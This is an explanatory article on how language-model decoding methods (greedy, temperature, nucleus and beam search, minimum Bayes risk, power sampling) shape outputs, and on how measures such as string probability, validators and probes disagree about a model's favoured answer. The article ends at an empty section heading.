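# Decoding, sampling and the gap between what a language model knows and what it says

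## How output is chosen and what counts as the model's own answer

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. A separate procedure picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the reply is complete. This picking is called decoding. The rule can be as simple as always taking the most probable piece. It can also involve drawing hundreds of replies and returning the most common one, or letting the model produce pages of reasoning before it answers. The decoding policy is the whole procedure that turns the model's probabilities into the text a user reads. Two products built on the same model can answer the same question differently because their decoding policies differ.

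An output is therefore evidence about the model and the decoding policy together. Sometimes the policy returns an answer that the model ranks below another by some other measure. How often that happens, and whether it makes the system dishonest, depends on which measure one accepts as the model's own ranking. There are several such measures, and they can produce different rankings for the same question.

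### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and Mistral-Small-3.1 has 131,072, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of computation, and ends with a probability distribution over the next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Researchers can record the numbers in the middle layers, which are called the model's internal states.

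The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If the answer *a* to a question *q* consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, then

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones. To compensate, researchers often take the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, called the length-normalised probability.

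Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This may not produce the most probable answer, because a high-probability first token can lead to low-probability continuations. An exact search for the most probable answer is infeasible for ordinary models because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Over many samples from the unaltered distribution, each answer appears with a frequency close to P(a | q).

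Most systems alter the distribution first. The usual control is temperature. Before computing probabilities, the model produces a raw score u for each token, called a logit, and the temperature T enters when the scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As T falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1 and sampling turns into greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 is equivalent and easier to do by hand. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling.

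Another alteration cuts off unlikely tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, found that text sampled from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, drifted into incoherence. They blamed the tail of the distribution, which holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to make a passage incoherent. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, where k is fixed. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then divides each probability by the set's total. The set shrinks when the model's distribution is concentrated and grows when many tokens are plausible. They reported that it typically held between one and a thousand candidates.

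Users of the leading commercial models can no longer change most of these settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Anthropic also instructs developers to omit these settings for Claude Fable 5.2. Outside researchers who want to vary them have to use other models. Moslonka and colleagues point out that when a system does expose probabilities, common software, including OpenAI's interface, typically reports them as computed at temperature 1, whatever temperature produced the text. Researchers can therefore compare the altered output with the unaltered distribution behind it.

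### The most probable string and the most probable meaning

The simplest candidate for the model's own answer is the string with the highest P(a | q). It is well defined, and one can often find it for short answers, but many different strings can express the same answer.

Holtzman, West and colleagues named the problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, though, and "bathtub", which is not on the list, takes a large share that "whirlpool bath" might have had. Another option, "puddle", can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada"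 when the researchers changed "USA" to "U.S. of A.".

One way to avoid penalizing an answer for rare wording is to divide its probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions.

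The harm this competition can do is limited. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability that synonyms take from the listed options. If the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options, regrouping synonyms cannot change which option ranks first. Shifting more probability onto the listed options also does not always make the model's answers more accurate.

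Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that a model will give "heart attack" a higher probability than "myocardial infarction" because people write it more often, though both are right. Rarity also affects answers that differ in meaning. A model asked for an example of a noble gas is far more likely to produce helium than oganesson. Both are correct, so oganesson's low probability is no sign that the model treats it as wrong.

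For paraphrases, at least, the problem can be fixed by adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning and ranking the totals. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this sum as a step towards "semantic entropy", a measure of how widely a model's probability spreads over different meanings. In practice, one samples several answers, groups them by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes it, two answers usually belong in the same group if each entails the other.

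A person or program has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and the standard programs do this poorly. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) ran entailment models on pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. The models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite error, giving an average of 0.91 to pairs that were alike except that one had the key fact wrong. A purpose-built comparison model did better, but the choice of "the most probable meaning" still depends on how sameness is judged, and a poor method can change the ranking.

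### A worked example

Suppose the question is who wrote a certain book, and the model gives four possible first tokens:

- A, a first name that three candidate authors share, has probability 0.36.
- B, a first name that two other candidates share, has 0.30.
- C1 and C2, two pen names of one further author, have 0.18 and 0.16. Each is a complete answer.

The three surnames after A have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two after B have 0.9 and 0.1. The middle column below gives the product of the probabilities along each path, and the right-hand column gives the shares when sampling at temperature 0.5.

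| Answer | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, first surname | 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.31 |
| A, second surname | 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 | 0.08 |
| A, third surname | 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 | 0.08 |
| B, first surname | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.32 |
| B, second surname | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| C, under either pen name | 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34 | 0.21 |

Greedy decoding takes A, then A's first surname, and returns an answer with probability 0.18. The most probable string is B with its first surname, at 0.27. The most probable meaning is C, at 0.34. These three methods select three different authors from the same probabilities, without any error in the model. If the method used to group answers by meaning treats C's two pen names as different people, C's probability splits into 0.18 and 0.16, and B becomes the most probable meaning as well.

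In this example, lowering the temperature moves the output further from what the model "really" holds, although people often lower it to get closer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities to 0.1296, 0.09, 0.0324 and 0.0256, which rescale to 0.47, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.09. Squaring and rescaling the surname probabilities raises A's first surname from 0.5 to 0.67 once A has been chosen, and B's from 0.9 to 0.99 once B has. Overall, the probability of A with its first surname rises from 0.18 to 0.31, while C's falls from 0.34 to 0.21. At temperature 0.25, the greedy answer leads with 0.56, and C is down to 0.06.

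Squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, and C's probability is split into two small portions. The larger effect comes from applying temperature one token at a time. The 0.36 for A is the combined probability of three rival authors, but at the first step it belongs to a single token, so cooling increases A's share. If one could square the probabilities of complete answers instead, C would keep 0.32 and B's first surname would lead with 0.40. Top-p truncation can eliminate C entirely. With p set to 0.6, the tokens A and B together reach 0.66, so the procedure discards both pen names.

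These numbers are invented, and with some other numbers all the measures agree. For example, if a single wording of one answer has more than half the probability, that wording is the most probable string, its meaning is the most probable meaning, and greedy decoding produces it.

### The validator's verdict and the probe's ranking

The remaining two measures are based on how the model rates an answer it is given, rather than how likely it is to produce that answer.

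A validator is the same model used to judge a proposed answer. The researcher gives it the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of "True" or "Yes". This removes much of the effect of wording, because the model no longer has to produce the words. A good validator can give "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same high score.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal states rather than its reply. Researchers train it on question-and-answer pairs that they have labelled as correct or incorrect. For a new question, they feed in each candidate answer and rank the candidates by the probe's output.

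In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) computed all these scores for one real question put to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the expected answer is "Volvo Buses", though "Volvo" is also acceptable. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Four of the six candidate answers scored as follows.

| Answer | Probability of the string | Validator's "True" | Probe |
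|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

The model's answer is BMW when judged by string probability, even after adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. The validator scores Volvo Buses and BMW Group equally. The probe ranks both correct answers highest, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

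A validator scores each answer separately, so its scores need not add up to 1, and in the table it accepts four answers that cannot all be right. One can still rank the answers by these scores, but the ranking carries little weight when all four are accepted. The probe ranks the right answer, Volvo Buses, above the others but gives it only 0.465, which is below one half, so it would have rejected that answer in a test of single answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so it cannot show how often internal and external scores differ in this way, though their formal definition of hidden knowledge is based on the same comparison.

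### Why none of the four is the model's belief by definition

None of these measures can simply be treated as what the model believes. That includes the probe, which reads the model's internal state rather than its output. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model can store the relevant information without believing it, just as an encyclopedia contains the information that Paris is the capital of France but has no beliefs.

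Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to a degree, before it is worth calling belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where one expects the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a claim and its negation do not both come out true and rephrasing a claim does not change the result. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects such as cities and arithmetic. And the model should use it in producing its output. A probe can be accurate and still fail the other three conditions. In earlier work, they took probes that had scored above 80% on simple facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original data,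 which could have been whether a statement was widely believed or easy to verify online.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a different worry about measures that rely on output. If a model's behavior changes with the wording of a prompt, it is unclear whether any one response expresses a belief. Rodriguez and colleagues go further, stating that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem.

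In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden quantity that every response reflects with some noise. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They asked 16 questions about each case, including direct requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. For each case, they then fitted a single number between 0 and 1 to some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Directly stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the hidden number, especially in strong models.

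This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models can be useful, if the only test of a belief is whether it predicts what the system does. The evidence covers yes-or-no unknowns, which don't involve paraphrases or rival correct answers. It does not settle what a model believes about who built a bus when different measures point to different companies. Smolin and Wilder also found that the hidden number changes while a model reasons, so "the model's answer" may refer to what it favoured before reasoning or after, and the two may differ. It is safer to state the measure when reporting a model's favoured answer, and to treat agreement between several measures as stronger evidence than a high score on one.

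### Accuracy and honesty

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A person who sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but inaccurate, and a misinformed liar may tell the truth by accident. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a system whether it aims to inform or to deceive, so knowing that a model has true beliefs is not enough to tell which it will do.

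Decoding can change either property without the other. Suppose in the worked example that the book's real author is A with the first surname. Greedy decoding then gives the right answer, even though it is neither the model's most probable string nor its most probable meaning. If the real author is C, the same output is wrong, and a policy that returned the most probable meaning would have been right. A benchmark that only counts correct answers would score these two cases differently, and its score would not show that the output differs from the model's favoured answer in both.

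Measuring honesty is harder because the output has to be compared with a second quantity, which must come from one of the contested measures. When Gemma answers "BMW", the answer matches its most probable string but conflicts with the probe's ranking. It would be wrong to call the answer a lie, because lying ordinarily involves an intention to mislead and the scores give no evidence of one. Gemma may simply have failed to produce something it encodes. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluations of deception assume a model has beliefs, which is a reason to check that assumption before treating a mismatch as dishonesty.

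Honesty also covers how confidently a model states an answer. In the worked example, no author has a probability as high as 0.35. A policy that picks the most probable meaning and states flatly that C wrote the book hides that about two thirds of the probability was on other people.

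## Beam search: more probable text that can be worse

In the worked example, greedy decoding misses the most probable string because it commits to a first name before evaluating the surnames. Beam search addresses this by keeping several partial answers open at once, and for years it was the standard way to decode machine translation systems. It usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding. But researchers found that past a certain point, translations got worse as the search found more probable text. Searching harder for probable text is therefore not a reliable way to get a model's best answer.

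### How beam search works

Beam search has one main setting, the width k, which is the number of answers it keeps at each step. It extends every partial answer on its list with every token in the vocabulary and scores each result by multiplying its token probabilities. It then ranks these results together with any finished answers, which it leaves unchanged, and keeps the k most probable. The search stops when the most probable answer on the list is finished. With k = 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

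With k = 2 in the worked example, the first step keeps A (0.36) and B (0.30) and drops both pen names. After the second step, the list holds B with its first surname (0.27) and A with its first surname (0.18). The search returns B, the most probable string. Beam search would not return C at any width, because it ranks individual strings and C's more common wording has a probability of only 0.18.

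Beam search can still miss the most probable string if it drops a partial answer whose later tokens would have been very probable. Researchers call this a search error. In a model error, the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one. More computation can remove search errors, but it doesn't fix model errors and may expose them.

### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two kinds of error by building an exact search for translation models. A text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so once a partial translation is less probable than some finished one, the search can discard every translation that begins with it. Stahlberg and Byrne started with the beam search result as the translation to beat, then worked through the remaining possibilities. They ran this search on 2,169 English news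 sentences, using an English-to-German model. The last column of the table gives BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Greedy and beam search produced usable German for these sentences only because they failed to find that translation. A beam width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. A review of the field, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), shows that BLEU scores peak at width 10 and then fall as the translations become too short.

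This result is old and comes from small translation systems. In a larger system from the same study, the empty translation was the most probable output for 25.8% of sentences, compared with 51.8% in the smaller one. But the causes are more general, and the same failure has appeared in much newer work.

### Why the most probable text can be bad

Length is one reason more probable text can be worse. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a Chinese-to-English model's scores for two translations of a headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model assigned a probability of about 1 in 2,700 to the empty string and about 1 in 15,000 to a good translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people". The empty string requires one improbable token, the one that ends the output, while the good translation's probability is the product of about a dozen token probabilities.

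Stahlberg and Byrne tested this explanation by restricting exact search to translations of the same length as the human one. The search finished in time on roughly half of their sentences, and on those it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. So the model's probabilities were a decent guide among translations of equal length. Ranking by length-normalised probability stopped the outputs from being too short, but exact search then scored 36.4, below beam search.

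Errors in the training data are another possible cause. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) describes earlier work in which some training examples contained a copy of the source sentence instead of a translation. Models trained on these examples gave such copies too much probability, and wider beams returned copies more often.

Yoshida and colleagues showed that the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model can be bad. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10. Each bad text is therefore more probable than any good abstract unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's most probable output is a bad text, although someone sampling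 from the model would almost never see one. With only 20 good answers, a bad text would be the most probable output only if ε were above one third. Open-ended requests are therefore far more vulnerable to this problem than questions with few right answers.

Even without any bad data, the most probable output, or mode, may be atypical of the distribution. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but almost every actual sequence has around 60. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 unaltered samples per sentence from their translation models. For sentences where the empty string appeared at all, it appeared about once in the 1,000 samples. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences outside the training domain, the samples included the beam search output less than 9% of the time. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while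 the beam search outputs were mostly too short. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the models had learned translation reasonably well and that searching for the mode was the wrong way to use them.

Holtzman and colleagues found a similar mismatch in open-ended writing. With a beam width of 32, GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, and at widths of 64 and above it stopped without writing anything. Each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable, so loops scored well. The probability of successive words varies much more in human writing.

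That leaves the question of why narrow beams work so well. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, showed that beam search is an exact search for something other than probability. Let the surprisal of a token be uₜ = −log P(token), so that improbable tokens have high surprisal. Greedy decoding then finds the text y that maximises

log P(y) − λ Σₜ (uₜ − the lowest surprisal available at step t)²

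as λ grows without limit. The second term penalises any step that departs far from the most probable token, and a version for sets of partial answers gives beam search. An empty translation begins with one very surprising token, so the penalty rules it out. Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer sentences whose information is spread evenly. In their translation tests, text with more even surprisal scored higher on BLEU, and exact search with such a penalty did about as well as beam search. On this account, many of beam search's errors do useful work.

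### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz recommend choosing the output that agrees best with everything else the model might have written. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding. It needs a utility function u(y, h), which scores a candidate h on the assumption that y is the right output, and it selects

h* = argmaxₕ Σ_y P(y | q) u(y, h)

Summing over all possible outputs is impractical, so practitioners draw S samples, compare each with all the others, and return the one with the highest average score. An empty string shares nothing with the other samples, so it scores badly even if it is the most probable output.

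Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples, with a word-overlap score as the utility, and got an average score of 30.2 on held-out training data, against 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for a single sample. The advantage over beam search came from Nepali and Sinhala. On English–German news, their method scored 34.4 and beam search scored 37.1.

The utility function determines what counts as agreement. If it gives 1 for an identical string and 0 otherwise, the method returns the most probable string, which is B in the worked example. If it gives 1 whenever two strings name the same author, the method returns C, which scores 0.34. A word-overlap score would give A's three rival authors credit for sharing a first name, which doesn't help when the question is who wrote a book. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) treats majority voting over final answers as the exact-match case. With free text, the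 method can only choose among the samples it has drawn, as *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out, so it cannot produce the right answer if none of them is right.

### Instruction-tuned models and factual questions

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of three 7-billion-parameter models to each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, that response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA tuned on instructions with full responses. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA's most probable response was not empty were factual requests with a single answer, which fits the argument about the number of good outputs.

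Beam search brings only small gains on short factual questions, even though these should suit it best. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with beam search of width 5 on three instruction-tuned models. Each cell below gives the greedy score, then the beam score.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, share of answers judged true | 62.9 → 63.6 | 66.3 → 66.9 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
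| FreshQA, strict grading | 30.0 → 28.8 | 26.3 → 25.7 | 24.3 → 25.5 |
| FActScore, facts in biographies | 47.1 → 44.9 | 47.0 → 48.2 | 40.7 → 41.4 |
| Natural Questions, word overlap | 25.2 → 24.4 | 14.9 → 13.7 | 22.9 → 20.4 |
| TriviaQA, word overlap | 54.6 → 58.5 | 54.4 → 58.4 | 56.0 → 56.6 |

The two largest gains are on TriviaQA, where a long answer loses points even if it is right. Ryu and colleagues found that telling the models to reply with a short phrase raised exact-match scores on the two short-answer tests by 5.5 to 21 points, so part of any difference on those tests may come from answer length. In one of their examples, Llama was asked which Northern European country had done best in the PISA school tests since 2015. It answered Finland under both greedy and beam search, but the expected answer was Estonia.

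*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a 34% hallucination rate under both methods for questions about images. Picking the most probable of 1,000 sampled short answers also gains little.

Wider beams can also do harm. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), beams of width 4, ranked by the model's own probabilities, lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's unchanged. The paper's explanation is that probability is a noisy guide to quality, so comparing more candidates makes it more likely that the winner scored highly because of noise. When a separately trained scoring model ranked the candidates instead, the same search improved all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The candidates were good enough, and the problem was using probability to choose among them.

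### Sharpening whole sequences

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a softer way to favour probable text. They raise the probability of each complete sequence x to a power α above 1 and sample from the result:

π(x) = P(x)^α / Σ P(x′)^α

Power sampling differs from sampling at low temperature. At each step, temperature 1/α adds up the probabilities of all the continuations of a token and then raises the sum to the power α, while power sampling raises each continuation's probability to the power α before adding. In the worked example with α = 2, A's first-token weight under temperature is 0.36² = 0.130, ahead of B's 0.090. Under power sampling, A's weight is 0.18² + 0.09² + 0.09² = 0.049, behind B's 0.27² + 0.03² = 0.074. After rescaling, A's first surname gets 0.18, and B's first surname leads.

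Power sampling thus removes A's advantage, but C is still at a disadvantage because it has two wordings. At α = 4, the setting Karan and Du used, B rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and C falls from 0.32 to 0.21.

The sum over all sequences is too large to compute, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it and decides whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to a power, with an adjustment for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each version. The unknown sum cancels out of this ratio. With ten attempts per block, the program generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at temperature 0.25 and 74.8%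 with power sampling, so lowering the temperature was enough to get most of the gain. After further training with reinforcement learning, the model solved 78.5%.

Later work makes it doubtful that the sharpened distribution is responsible for the rest. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, showed that practical samplers do not reach the target distribution and in effect keep the most probable candidates. On Qwen2.5-7B, one such sampler scored 70.6% on MATH500, and duplicating the most probable partial texts every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. They then trained models to match the target closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen rose to 78.4%, from 75.4% at low temperature, but the base model collapsed into overly short outputs. The same length bias caused the empty translation seven years earlier, and in both cases the cruder methods avoided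 it because they did not reach their target.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that beam search gave Qwen3-4B-Base no real gain over greedy decoding on harder competition problems, and that the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that power sampling can raise the total probability of correct solutions and still make a majority vote less accurate. The vote got worse in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. A correct answer often has several moderately probable derivations, while a rival wrong answer may have a single very probable one. Sharpening the distribution favours that single derivation, so the wrong answer can gain votes.

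### When a better search helps

A better search recovers what the model favours if that means the most probable string, and it is safest when the answer is short and has essentially one wording. Beam search can still supply the candidates if the goal is to find the most probable meaning. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) found that beams cover more of a model's probability than random samples from the same kind of model, partly because they contain fewer duplicates. In the worked example, a beam of width 4 ends with B, A and both pen names, which together hold 0.79 of the probability. Adding the probabilities of C's two pen names then puts C first.

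For long or open-ended text, the most probable string may be empty, repetitive or atypical, and finding it reveals little about the rest of the distribution. Search also can't help when the most probable answer is wrong. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 on the question about the Volvo bus, so no other string could have more than 0.239, and an exact search would return "BMW" too. A policy that answers "Volvo Buses" has to rank the candidates by something other than string probability.

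## Temperature: what randomness does to factual accuracy

Sampling, unlike beam search, is random, and temperature controls how random it is. People often recommend a temperature of zero, or close to it, when facts matter, because a random draw can pick a name or date that the model rates as unlikely. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that follows this advice, using a temperature of 0.2 as one of several safeguards against invented clinical content. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which deals with industrial uses, rejects the idea, arguing that a low temperature makes outputs more repeatable but cannot supply a fact that the model lacks or correct one that it learned wrongly.

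Randomness can change how often answers are right, how much they vary between runs, and whether a reader can tell that the model is unsure. Most experiments measure only average accuracy, and they find smaller effects than the advice suggests.

### Questions about documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents in the prompt, using 172 billion tokens. A program filled a database with invented facts and wrote the documents from templates, so every question had a known answer and scoring required no human or AI judge. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Any specific answer to one of these was a fabrication. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). All the models received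 prompts of about 32,000 tokens, 26 also received 128,000 and 11 received 200,000.

The table shows which temperature gave the best score in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware.

| Measure | Zero was best | One of the three higher settings was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 | 39 |
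| Avoiding fabrication | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models. This overstates the result, because the right-hand column pools three settings. If temperature made no difference, zero would be best in about a quarter of the 90 cases, or 22, but it was best at avoiding fabrication in 42. Zero is therefore a sensible first guess, though often not the best setting.

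The differences were also small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had a gap of 7.9 points. The largest gaps, of 10 to 12 points, came on questions that required combining documents. By comparison, the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

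In Roig's figures at 32,000 tokens, choosing the temperature and hardware that minimise fabrication, instead of those that maximise accuracy, lowers the fabrication rate by less than one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models, and by 3.5 points at most. Some of that difference is noise. Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, both at temperature zero.

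Prompt length affected accuracy far more than temperature did. The median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy as prompts grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next 80B held up best, with its lowest fabrication rate rising from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 10.3% at 200,000. For GLM 4.6, the rate rose from 7.0% to 69.5%. Temperature made less difference to accuracy in the longest prompts, where most gaps were under 2 points.

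Temperature zero did have one clear drawback with long prompts, where models more often got stuck in loops and ran on until they hit the length limit. With 128,000 tokens, this happened to 14.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at temperature zero and 2.1% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. Once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating, whereas an occasional random token can break the loop. Google's guidance for Gemini 3, quoted in *HalluHard* (2026), strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 because lower settings may cause looping or worse performance.

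### Questions answered from memory

Roig's test supplied the facts in the prompt, whereas Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested models from memory on 1,094 questions. Reputable sources disagree on the answer to each question. For example, some give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Pan and colleagues told the models to state every answer they recalled and to say so if they knew none. They counted a reply as complete if it gave all the documented answers, and as failed if it gave none of them or added a wrong one. They compared temperatures 0 and 1 on four models and kept everything else fixed.

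| Model | Complete at 0 | Complete at 1 | Failed at 0 | Failed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point for every model, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Failures changed by up to 1.4 points, with three models doing slightly better at temperature zero and one slightly worse. The format probably helps explain this stability, because a reply can mention both dates and the model does not have to choose one.

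Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found a much larger effect. For each of five models and three sets of trivia and reading questions, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They raised the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 2.0, sampling ten short answers per question at each step. Accuracy fell steadily for every model, in some cases by more than 60% for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. It fell less for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

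Fastowski and colleagues call the first temperature at which fewer than half of the samples are right the breaking temperature, t. They combine it with H, the average entropy of the answer's token distributions at temperature zero, which runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even spread over ten candidate tokens. In its simplest form, their robustness score is

f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1), rescaled as (f + 1) / (f + 2)

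An answer with H = 0.1 that breaks at t = 1.2 scores 0.75, and one that still hasn't broken at t = 2.0 scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.94 for Qwen2.5 14B. Entropy and breaking temperature were only loosely related, with an average correlation of about −0.5 for most of the models. Names broke most easily and numbers least easily. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because a name usually takes more tokens, and any of them can go wrong.

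Their choice of questions explains part of the contrast with Pan and colleagues. They used only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, so randomness could only do harm. This left out questions that a model gets wrong at zero but sometimes gets right when sampling. The experiment therefore measures how fragile correct answers are, not how much accuracy a user would lose overall by raising the temperature.

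### When temperature matters

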